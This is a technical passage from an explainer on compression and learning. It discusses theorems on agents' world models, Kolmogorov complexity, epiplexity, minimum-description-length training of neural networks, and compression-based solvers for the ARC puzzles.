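- The agent's decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines its reward. Closing the harbour does not change the weather.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves.
- The agent must cope with every local intervention, meaning one that changes a variable without reference to the others, and with random mixtures of these.
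- The model must include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.

Under these conditions, the result holds for almost all environments and covers every variable that influences the reward. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, one can recover an approximate causal graph that may omit arrows for weak effects. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions after such interventions.

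Compressing passive records does not meet the third condition, because Markov equivalent graphs describe such records equally well. A reversed arrow in the harbour master's graph therefore causes losses only when someone intervenes. Richens and Everitt note that supervised learning has the same limitation.

A language model can learn about interventions from the many reports in its training text of experiments and of actions that went wrong. The theorem would apply to a model shown to make good decisions under all the interventions the theorem covers. A low cross-entropy loss on text is not evidence that a model does this, and as the example of ten identical mechanisms showed, it does not even show how a model stores what it has learned.

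### Agents that reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps, and for each goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They show that one can then calculate, from the agent's choices alone, the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

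√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 0.75 points if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps. If the true probability is only 1%, the limit for 101 steps is about 1.5 points. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might contain almost no information about how often such a rare event occurs.

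In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and the one it pursues reveals what it knows. For example, to find out how often pressing a button opens a door, one could ask the agent to choose between making the door open at most k times in 100 presses and making it open more than k times. If the agent chooses well and its choice switches when k is about 30, the door opens on about 30% of presses.

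The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can reach every state from every other, and that the probabilities never change. Few real settings meet these assumptions. Even when they hold, one can recover only the effects of the agent's own actions. If none of its actions can move the barometer's needle separately from the air pressure, knowing the effects of all its actions does not show which of the two causes the other to change.

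Richens and colleagues also consider agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. An agent can know which button is more likely to open the door without knowing whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. A language model differs because it outputs probabilities directly, but predicting long texts is not enough for the theorem about long goals to apply to it.

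An agent can also succeed at a single task without an accurate explicit model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three kinds of agent that contain a network that predicts the consequences of their actions. The tasks were simple simulations, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They gave each network a starting point and a recorded series of actions, let it predict many steps ahead, and compared its predictions with the internal state the agent computed from what really happened.

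Some agents that learned from images earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward-trained parts of one agent, TD-MPC2, and planned with the prediction network alone. With image input, performance then dropped sharply on two of the three tasks. In a larger version of TD-MPC2, trained on 30 tasks, prediction accuracy had no detectable relation to reward.

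These findings are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The agents in the three simple simulations each learned one task, so the theorem does not imply that they know how their whole environment works. Even for a more general agent, the theorem implies only that its choices as a whole contain this information, which might be spread across the networks that select actions rather than stored in the network labelled a world model.

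## Why can Kolmogorov complexity not serve as the training target?

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so no training procedure can score models by it. We can always find upper bounds on K(x), but we can almost never show that a description is the shortest. Limiting the running time makes the measure computable but changes which description is shortest. For a learner with limited computing power, the output of a tiny program can be indistinguishable from noise, and the best usable model can be longer than the program that produced the data.

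### The search for a complex string

Suppose a million-bit program computes K(x) for every string x. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each and prints the first one whose complexity is at least two million bits. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs shorter than two million bits.

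The second program consists of the first one and a few lines for the search, so it might be 1,001,000 bits long. But it prints a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. Making the first program longer would not help, because we could raise the threshold, and a higher threshold takes only a few more bits to state.

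Running all programs, shortest first, until one prints x is not a reliable way to find the shortest program for x, because some programs never stop. If a 50-bit program is still running after a year, it may print x the next day or run forever, and no general method can determine which.

### Upper limits without lower ones

The length of a compressed file plus its decompressor is an upper bound on K(x). We could also run all programs for longer and longer and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length would eventually equal K(x), but we would have no way of knowing when it had.

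Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that lower limits on Kolmogorov complexity are almost impossible to establish. For any sound system of mathematical proof, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. If it could, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one that some string's complexity exceeds L, then print that string. When L is greater than the program's length, this leads to the same contradiction as above, because the program is a description of the string shorter than L. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), L is often no more than a few thousand bits.

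Almost all long strings are far more complex than that. After a million tosses of a fair coin, we can be practically certain that the record's complexity is about a million bits. But as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out, we cannot check this for any particular record. Likewise, the size of *tufazip*'s compressed Wikipedia file is only an upper limit on the complexity of the original file. Nobody can prove that the shortest program for that file is longer than a few thousand bits, although nobody expects it to be so short.

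Comparing hypotheses is no easier. If the shortest known description takes 10,000 bits under one hypothesis and 10,200 under another, a shorter description found later could reverse the order.

A learner might still estimate how much compression progress remains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study how the shortest known description of a string shrinks as the allowed running time grows. They prove that, under certain priors over strings, the probability of a further drop falls exponentially with the length of the plateau since the last drop. A long plateau is then evidence that little progress remains, but only if the data resemble typical strings from such a prior.

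### Adding a price for time

The simplest computable substitute is time-bounded complexity, Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Every program now either finishes in time or is out of the running, so we could in principle try them all. Leonid Levin's version sets no fixed limit. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length and minimises

Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of [ length of p + log₂(steps p takes) ].

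The choice of measure can change which program wins. Suppose three programs print the same million bits.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus log₂ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the data | 1,000,000 | 2^20 | 1,000,020 |
| Uses approximate rules and corrections | 50,000 | 2^40 | 50,040 |
| Applies the exact law by brute force | 2,000 | 2^100,000 | 102,000 |

Kolmogorov complexity favours the exact law. A limit of 2^50 steps favours the approximate rules instead, and a limit of 2^30 steps favours the list. Levin's measure, like the 2^50 limit, favours the approximate rules here. A time limit therefore excludes any true law that takes too long to apply, and someone has to choose the limit.

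Levin's measure avoids that choice, but it gives very little weight to running time. If the exact law took 2^200 steps, its total would be only 2,200 bits. It would still have the lowest total, although no computer could ever run it. Finding short programs is also slow, even when they run quickly. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

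Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior similarly changes Solomonoff's universal prior by giving less weight to slow programs as well as long ones. This makes the prior computable, but by Putnam's argument it loses Solomonoff's guarantee of convergence for every computable process.

### Separating structure from noise

Even if we could compute K(x), it would not measure how much there is to learn from x. A record of coin flips can have the same complexity as a large, intricate program. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) says that Kolmogorov complexity entangles structure with irreducible randomness.

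In the 1970s Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate them. A model of x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. A two-part code first describes the set, which takes K(S) bits, and then picks out x from its members, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The Kolmogorov structure function gives the size of the smallest set available for each amount spent on the model:

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α }.

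For the 1,000 coin flips with 700 heads, and leaving out the few bits that all the models share, the costs are as follows.

| Model | Bits for the set | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences of 1,000 flips | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequences with exactly 700 heads | 10 | 876 | 886 |
| The same, with the first 100 flips fixed | 98 | 788 | 886 |
| The record alone | 886 | 0 | 886 |

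The first 10 bits of the model save 124 bits elsewhere. After that, each added bit saves only one, because the model is copying out flips. The last three models have the same total description length, so minimizing it cannot determine which of them to choose, even though the last one encodes all the noise.

Sophistication settles the tie by taking the simplest of these models. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) defines it as the smallest K(S) for which

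K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c,

where c is a small allowance. If the flips have no other pattern, the sophistication of this record is about 10 bits. In general, as *Meaningful Information* explains, the shortest two-part description falls to K(x) once the model may be as complex as the sophistication, and a larger model brings no further saving.

This model is the natural candidate for the true process. It contains every regularity that shortens the description, and x is a typical member of the set, as we would expect if it had been picked at random. But the model can differ from the true process. The fair coin that lands heads 100 times in a row still gets the model "always heads". Stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits for 1,000 flips and 20 for a million, although the coin is the same. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) counts this unlimited growth of sophistication,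 even in such simple cases, as a weakness. *Algorithmic information theory* reports that for some strings, the only adequate model is essentially the string itself.

Sophistication is no easier to compute than K. Even approximating it means searching for a model and the shortest way to pick out x at the same time. Simply adding a time limit doesn't work either. Moshe Koppel's version of the definition, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) recounts, uses programs as models and requires them to halt on every input. This rules out a general-purpose interpreter, which could otherwise serve as a tiny model for any data. Finzi and colleagues show that once the comparison is with time-bounded complexity, an interpreter with a built-in timer satisfies the rule because it always halts. Its length is fixed and all the structure moves into its input, so every string has almost no sophistication.

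### A million pseudorandom bits

Suppose the data are a million bits from a cryptographic generator, which stretches a random 128-bit seed into a long sequence. If the generator's program is 3,000 bits long, the data have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 3,128 bits, because the program and seed together describe them completely. This short description is also the process that produced the data. The program runs in a fraction of a second, so time-bounded complexity and Levin's measure are small too.

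Even a learner that knew the generator would still have to find the seed. There are 3.4 × 10^38 possible seeds, and testing them all at a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years. Nobody knows a practical shortcut for a good generator. The learner can't approach the seed step by step either, because a seed with one wrong bit produces a sequence that matches only about half of the data's bits, as coin flips would.

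The best description the learner can find is therefore a list of the data, which is about 320 times as long as the generator and seed. Its loss stays at one bit per bit of data, as it would for real coin flips, so a long plateau here is no evidence that a much shorter description exists.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract. They consider a source X that could produce many different data sets, and all programs P that can both generate samples and calculate probabilities within T steps. The best program minimises the expected length of a two-part code:

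P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data sets that X produces. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which measures what remains unpredictable.

Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can state that all sequences are equally likely. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same holds for pseudorandom bits. If no feasible test can tell n bits of output from coin flips with an advantage greater than ε, then

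H_T ≥ n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. For a million bits and an ε of one in a trillion, the time-bounded entropy is at least about 999,998 bits.

This theorem averages over all possible seeds. If the source always used the same seed, a program containing that seed would again give a very short description, because the time limit applies only to running a program, not to finding it. The practical estimates avoid this problem by considering only networks that someone has managed to train.

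### Measuring what a network has learned

The easier estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, which came to 100 billion bits in the earlier example of a trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one upper limit from another, and the result need not be an upper limit. Yang and colleagues justify a version of it only for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly.

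*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more rigorous method with two networks. The teacher learns from real data. The student generates candidate samples, and a selection rule accepts one so that the accepted samples follow the teacher's probabilities. The student then trains on the accepted sample. A receiver with the same starting student and the same random numbers can generate the same candidates, so the message needs to contain only the index of the accepted one. This takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student, and almost none if their probabilities match.

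The messages are enough to rebuild the student, so they are a real description of it. Their length does not depend directly on the number of weights or on how noisy the data are. Encoding can be extremely slow, but one can calculate the length without sending anything, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

Qiu and colleagues obtain about one bit per weight for language models with a standard balance between size and data. They also find that larger models need fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights grows a hundredfold. Counting 16 bits for every weight therefore greatly exaggerates how much a network has learned. Even this code gives only an upper limit, since it includes information that the student learns and later forgets. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimate is a convenient training target, because neither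 gives gradient descent a signal that takes little compute to obtain for each batch of data.

### Similar programs, different amounts of structure

Finzi and colleagues tested epiplexity on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify any rule. Given a row of 64 cells, the networks had to predict the row 48 steps later.

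Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict the result, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high. The three generating programs have almost the same length, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish them.

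With five billion tokens of each kind of data, English text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise to the networks. For larger data sets, Finzi and colleagues derive a formula from published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more data and larger models. With unlimited computation and D tokens, it gives

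S = [β/(1 − β)] D₀^β D^(1−β),

where β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls with more data. With their constants, a trillion tokens of text have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, which is around 3% of the total description. The same number of tokens from images of 32 by 32 pixels gives about 5 billion bits. These figures rely on the rough estimate from the loss curve and assume that the scaling laws continue to hold.

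### The order of prediction

For a learner with unlimited computation, describing X first and then Y takes as many bits as the reverse, so total description length can't be used to distinguish a cause from its effect. With limited computation, this symmetry can fail. Let X be a random string, and let Y be the output when X is put through a one-way function that pairs each string with exactly one other. Such a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropies then have a larger sum when Y is described first, and that the gap grows with string length.

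This might reveal a causal direction, but only if the mechanism is hard to reverse. Temperature, for example, is about as easy to predict from altitude as altitude is from temperature. The order that gives the shorter description is also not always the better one to learn from. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games that listed either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict and increased both entropy and epiplexity. Yet after further training, the networks that learned from this order were better at judging who was ahead in a position, and about as good at chess puzzles.

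### A model more complex than the process

A network trained to predict data can have to learn a method that the process generating the data does not contain. Finzi and colleagues built a simple example, in which a program generates sequences of eight symbols from a random table of the probabilities of each symbol following another. The network is given the table with some parts missing, followed by the sequence. It has to use the parts it is given and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far, whereas the program never estimates anything. Epiplexity was higher when between one and seven of the eight parts were missing than when the network was given all or none of the table.

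Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best model can be than the generating program, but they have not proved this.

A second experiment used rule 54 and a prediction 64 steps ahead. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. At small compute budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description. As the budget grew, their total description got shorter and their epiplexity rose. Finzi and colleagues suggest that they were learning increasingly many of the patterns that rule 54 produces, such as gliders, which move along the row and collide. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself. This explanation is inferred from the code lengths, since the experiment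 did not identify the mechanisms inside the networks.

If it is right, the direct networks did not gradually approach the true process as their total descriptions got shorter. They kept shortening those descriptions by becoming more complex, although the true rule takes only eight bits. A learner that stopped just before the threshold would have had its shortest description so far, but its model would have been quite unlike the rule.

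The difference would matter if we wanted to predict the effect of an intervention, such as flipping a cell in row 32. We could flip that cell in the step-by-step network's own row 32 and let it continue, but the direct network doesn't produce a row 32 to change.

Finzi and colleagues consider this sudden simplification unusual. For natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure at any realistic budget. A short program that simulated the laws of physics might describe the data better, but it would take far too long to run. The claim that the shortest description is the true one could therefore hold for an unlimited learner but not for any system we can train. A trainable system can at best approach the shortest description for its budget. That description may contain real regularities, just as gliders are real patterns in rule 54, but with a larger budget, a different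 account of the same data could replace them.

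## What happens when a computable description length is the training objective?

Training on description length helps in some small cases, but it can fail in two ways. A wrong model may have a shorter description than the correct one, or training may never find the shorter description. Experiments on small networks have produced both failures. To tell them apart, researchers build a correct model by hand and compute its description length. If training ends with a wrong model whose description is shorter than the hand-built model's, the problem is the objective, unless an even shorter correct model exists. If the trained model's description is longer, the objective favoured the correct model and training failed to find it.

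### The price of a noisy weight

Training on L(M) + L(D|M) requires a code for the weights. Stating a weight to many decimal places wastes bits if the data barely constrain it. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed a way to avoid this waste, the "bits back" argument, which underlies the variational codes that Blier and Ollivier tested.

As in COMIC, each weight has a distribution Q and a prior P. The sender draws a value from Q and encodes it with a code based on P, and the receiver recovers the random bits used to draw it.

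Suppose P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. On a grid with steps of about a millionth, stating the weight's value takes 21.5 bits on average, and the receiver gets 18.7 of them back. The net length is 2.8 bits, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P). A grid a thousand times finer adds about ten bits to both the stated and the returned amounts, so the net length stays the same. If the data require the weight to be ten times as precise, the net length rises to 6.1 bits. If Q is the same as P, it is zero.

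The training objective is the number of bits needed to describe the weights plus the number needed to encode the data. Widening Q reduces the bits needed for the weights but makes the predictions noisier. Both terms change smoothly, so gradient descent can minimise their sum.

### A code for whole networks

Most networks are trained with a cruder penalty than description length, or with none. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) objects that a weight close to zero can still contain a lot of information, since its decimal places could store a long message.

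They write each weight as a fraction instead. The code has one bit for the sign, followed by the numerator and the denominator, each a binary number preceded by a marker that gives its length. The weights 2/5 and 1/10 take 13 bits each, while 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000, takes 57. The L2 penalty for 0.02234 is a twentieth of the penalty for 1/10, so L2 favours the weight with the much longer description.

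In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) use this code in an objective for small recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what came before. Their L(M) also includes the number of units, each unit's type and activation function, and the connections between units.

Gradient descent cannot minimise this total, because the total does not vary smoothly with the weights. Changing a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 increases its description length from 13 bits to 51, and other nearby values may take more or fewer bits with no trend between them. Abudy and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly picks two networks at random and replaces the worse-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. A mutation may change a weight or an activation function, or add or remove a unit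 or connection. Each run took up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores, although the selected networks take fewer than 500 bits to describe.

### Six formal languages

Abudy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next symbol in six artificial languages, using 500 example strings from each. For each language, the starting population included one copy of a network that gives every possible next symbol its exact probability, so the experiments tested whether an objective would keep a correct solution, not whether the search could find one.

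The table adds up their figures for model and training data. The last three columns show how far the code length on test strings exceeded the optimum.

| Language | Exact network, total bits | Network chosen by MDL, total bits | Test excess, MDL | Test excess, L1 | Test excess, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 1,671 | 1,668 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% |
| The same, then as many c's | 1,725 | 1,725 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
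| Matched brackets (Dyck-1) | 1,657 | 1,657 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% |
| Two kinds of matched brackets (Dyck-2) | 2,701 | 2,457 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% |
| Nested sums | 3,548 | 3,012 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| A fragment of English | 3,103 | 2,646 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% |

MDL came closest to the optimum on every language. L1 and L2 usually led to larger networks that fitted chance patterns in the 500 training strings. On Dyck-2, for example, the L2 network encoded the training data in 125 fewer bits than the exact network, but its own description was 1,669 bits longer.

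However, the network that MDL chose for Dyck-2 is not the true grammar. It takes 327 bits to describe, compared with 579 for the exact network, and needs only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. Its total description length is therefore 243 bits shorter, although it predicts new strings slightly worse. Abudy and colleagues report that some of the networks chosen by MDL approximate the right probabilities while still using counters and stacks, the kinds of memory these languages require. We can't tell from the 2% excess on new strings whether this network does so. The test strings for the bracket languages also have at most ten symbols, so the test would miss errors that appear only in deeper nesting.

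In a second experiment, in which mutations could change only the weights, the search under MDL found a shorter exact network, which takes 490 bits. Its total is 2,612 bits, still 154 more than the inexact network's. To have a lower total on these data, an exact network would have to take fewer than about 336 bits. Nobody knows whether such a network exists. If it does, the objective favors it over the inexact one, and the search failed to find it.

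More data would probably reverse the preference too. The inexact network needs about 0.0175 more bits per training string than the exact one. If that rate held in a larger sample, the 490-bit exact network would have the shorter total description length after about 9,300 strings. Preferring the inexact network is then reasonable for a small sample but mistaken about the process, like preferring the fair coin after 520 heads.

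The error in the English fragment is potentially worse, because the chosen network gave at least one correct next word a probability of zero, which makes the true code length infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with a tiny positive number before calculating the 2% excess.

MDL also had an advantage on the three simplest languages, because their exact networks came from earlier searches that minimised description length. Those searches also support MDL, since they found correct solutions without being given them. But the earlier work failed to learn Dyck-2 this way, and Abudy and colleagues attribute that failure to the limits of the search.

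### Gradient descent from a correct start

For three of the languages, Abudy and colleagues also had exact or nearly exact networks that gradient descent could train. They trained these networks from the correct weights with L1, L2 or no penalty, and the networks moved away from the correct solution in every case. On Dyck-1, the test excess grew from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2, but only to 1.0% without a penalty.

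This is weaker evidence against the usual penalties than it seems. Abudy and colleagues tested each penalty at only one strength, though developers normally tune it, and on Dyck-1 both penalties made even the training data harder to encode. The measured description lengths are also misleading. Without any penalty, the description of the Dyck-1 weights grew from 148 bits to 4,876 while the predictions hardly changed. Gradient descent leaves weights with many decimal places, and the fraction code uses bits to encode all of them, whether or not they affect the predictions. A bits-back code would use few bits for the digits that don't.

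Lan and colleagues found a clearer failure with an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, on the language with equal numbers of a's and b's. They built an LSTM by hand that counts correctly up to 1,500 of each letter. The best one they trained in the usual way first failed at 73 of each. Its training strings had at most 21 of each, and its validation strings had at most 71. With the fraction code in the objective, the hand-built network became an optimum among the nearby weight settings they examined, but they did not run a search to find it.

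### When small weights mean short programs

Under other conditions, a penalty on the size of the weights does approximate description length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, with unlimited memory, and whose weights must be multiples of a fixed step δ. For a function f with a long shortest program, the smallest possible penalty is approximately

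K(f) / log₂ K(f),

measured in units of δ² for the L2 penalty.

With fixed steps, a weight is either zero or at least δ in size, so no one can hide information in tiny decimals, and the penalty limits the number of non-zero weights. Describing a network with N non-zero weights takes about N log₂ N bits, most of which specify where those weights are. Conversely, one can store a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight carries about 20 bits through its position, so a program of a million bits needs about 50,000 of them.

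Training with an L2 penalty of the right strength would therefore, at its best possible solution, compress about as well as the shortest two-part code, in the sense that the ratio of the two lengths approaches 1 as the task becomes more complex. But if the shortest description takes a billion bits, an excess of 1% is ten million bits, far more than the likely difference between two causal hypotheses. The theorem also applies only to the best solution. Gradient descent can't reliably reach that solution, because the penalty there would give a close estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general.

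Musat also considered drawing the weights at random as a possible way to obtain Solomonoff's universal prior. As the network grows, almost all draws either have large penalties or produce no output.

### An objective with a guarantee

The result of minimising description length depends on how the weights are encoded, and a poor code may have no short codeword for some regularity. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) ask for a code that can express any regularity briefly. As in Blier and Ollivier's comparison, the receiver already has the inputs and needs only the labels.

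A transformer of fixed size can perform only a limited computation, so they consider a family of ever larger transformers, each with its own code. Let R stand for limits on running time and memory, and K_R(f) for the length of the shortest program that computes f within them. The family is asymptotically optimal if its shortest two-part description of any labels is at most

min over f of [ K_R(f) − log₂ p_f(labels) ] + c,

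where p_f(labels) is the probability that f gives the labels, and c is a constant that depends neither on the data nor on R. As the limits rise, the total approaches the best that any two-part code could achieve, apart from the constant.

To prove that such a family exists, Shaw and colleagues use ALTA, a compiler that translates symbolic programs into transformer weights, to make a transformer imitate a universal computer. The transformer acts as an interpreter for a program stored in adjustable tokens placed before the input. Larger limits require more layers and more tokens, but the interpreter stays the same. Describing a 500-bit program therefore takes 500 bits plus a fixed number of bits for the interpreter, however large the transformer is.

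This first code gives zero probability to all weights that do not encode such a program, so it would be useless for ordinary training. Shaw and colleagues then prove the same guarantee for a code that gradient descent can work with. It uses the bits-back code length, with a prior that mixes several normal distributions and can adapt during training. If the weights cluster around a few values, the prior can put a narrow peak at each one, and specifying a peak takes few bits. All layers share one set of weights, so extra layers do not lengthen the description. Tokens beyond the end of the program keep their prior distribution, so they add no bits.

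Large transformers usually have separate weights in every layer, and developers enlarge them by widening the layers. Shaw and colleagues also tried storing the program in the weight matrices, but found that this makes the number of weights grow with the square of the program's length. Their guarantee has the same weakness as the invariance theorem, because the constant may exceed any difference that matters in a finite data set. It also applies only to the minimum of the objective, which training still has to find.

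### Odd or even

Shaw and colleagues tested the second code on parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The 100,000 training strings had up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40. A short program can solve parity for strings of any length by reading the digits in order and flipping one bit of memory at each 1. The researchers compiled this program into a transformer with 42 layers, enough for one digit per layer, and compared it with transformers trained from random weights.

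| Starting weights and objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, prediction loss only | not counted | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random, description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built, description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The description found by training is more than 3,000 times as long as the hand-built network's, so the failure here lies in the search. It is also 28 times as long as a plain list of the training labels, which would take only about 100,000 bits, and accuracy on longer strings was only ten percentage points better than guessing. With plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, the weights still took 2.4 million bits, and the network no longer fitted even the training labels.

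To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network to copy four binary digits. A hand-built solution took 99 bits in total, while the best network trained from random weights took 337. Reaching 337 required counting only a hundredth of the weights' description length during training. When training counted the full length, the network stored less than 3 bits in its weights and got 54% of its outputs right.

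In the hand-built solution, the weights have only three values and the prior has a narrow peak at each. During training from random weights, the prior collapsed into a single broad hump, which makes the weights take more bits to describe. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, of which 900 are 0, 50 are 20 and 50 are −10. With three narrow peaks, specifying which peak each weight belongs to takes about 570 bits in total. With one hump wide enough to cover all three values, and weights that need a precision of about 0.1, the total is about 5,600 bits.

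A plausible explanation is that the initial random weights have no clusters, so a prior with a broad hump gives them the shortest code. Once the prior is broad, moving a weight towards a common value shortens the code very little, so no clusters form. Shaw and colleagues observed the collapse only in the small network and offer it as one possible cause of the failure on parity. They suggest using training procedures that discourage the collapse, or a different code.

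### Compressing one puzzle at a time

Gradient descent has had more success minimizing part of a description length. In each puzzle of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, train a separate network with 76,000 weights on each puzzle, starting from random weights and using no other data. Their program, CompressARC, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. An ordinary image network, also trained on each puzzle alone, solved 0.75%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, lists CompressARC as the winner of third prize for papers.

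The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into a probability for each colour in every square, including the squares of the missing answer. The training objective is the number of bits needed to encode z with bits-back coding, plus the number needed to correct the network's predictions of the known grids. The answer can take any form, so it should be whatever lets the rest of the puzzle be described in the fewest bits.

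In one puzzle, the rule is to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. At the end of training, only four of the 18 parts of z still contained information. These four recorded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is close to how a person would state the rule. In some runs, one of the four also lost its information, and the program usually failed to recover the correct answer. This resembles the failure on parity, because in both cases the search loses something that the short description needs.

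Liao and Gu present the objective as an approximation to the length of a complete program, but it leaves out the network's weights, which differ from puzzle to puzzle. For comparison, *MADIL* (2025), a program-search system for the same puzzles, encodes each square of a grid in log₂ 10 bits, so a ten-by-ten grid takes 332 bits plus a few for its size. A puzzle with seven such grids takes about 2,300 bits, and CompressARC's full description would be shorter only if its 76,000 weights took less than 0.03 bits each. CompressARC is therefore good evidence for limiting the information in z and designing the network around the puzzles' symmetries, but it does not test full description length.

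### Searching for programs directly

If the model is a program instead of a network, its length is easy to count and every bit can have a meaning. *MADIL* scores each candidate program with a two-part code, adding the program's length to the length of the example grids when encoded using that program. But the programs are discrete, so the search needs something other than a gradient to guide it.

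AlexNot, a system from 2026, uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress the examples in a puzzle, with hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 usually combine several rules, and the benchmark leaves out puzzles that brute-force search could solve. AlexNot contains no neural network and uses 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035.

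Other systems now score far higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on this year's private test and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, reached 91.25%. Last year's winning score was 24.03%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which agents based on a language model with 176 billion weights write programs, test them on the examples and revise them. It ran for twelve hours on four graphics processors. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a cheaper approach, which trains a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles.

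| System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 20% |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 44% |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-2 | 7% |
| AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | 13.33% |
| AlexNot with last year's winning neural system | ARC-AGI-2, competition leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Frieder's agents | ARC-AGI-2, public leaderboard | 87.22% |
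| Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2, private test | 91.25% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 13% and 87% is too large to explain that way. Frieder's system also searches for programs, but a pretrained language model proposes them. AlexNot has only a small set of hand-written hints to guide its search, and its low cost suggests that compression can still produce useful results.

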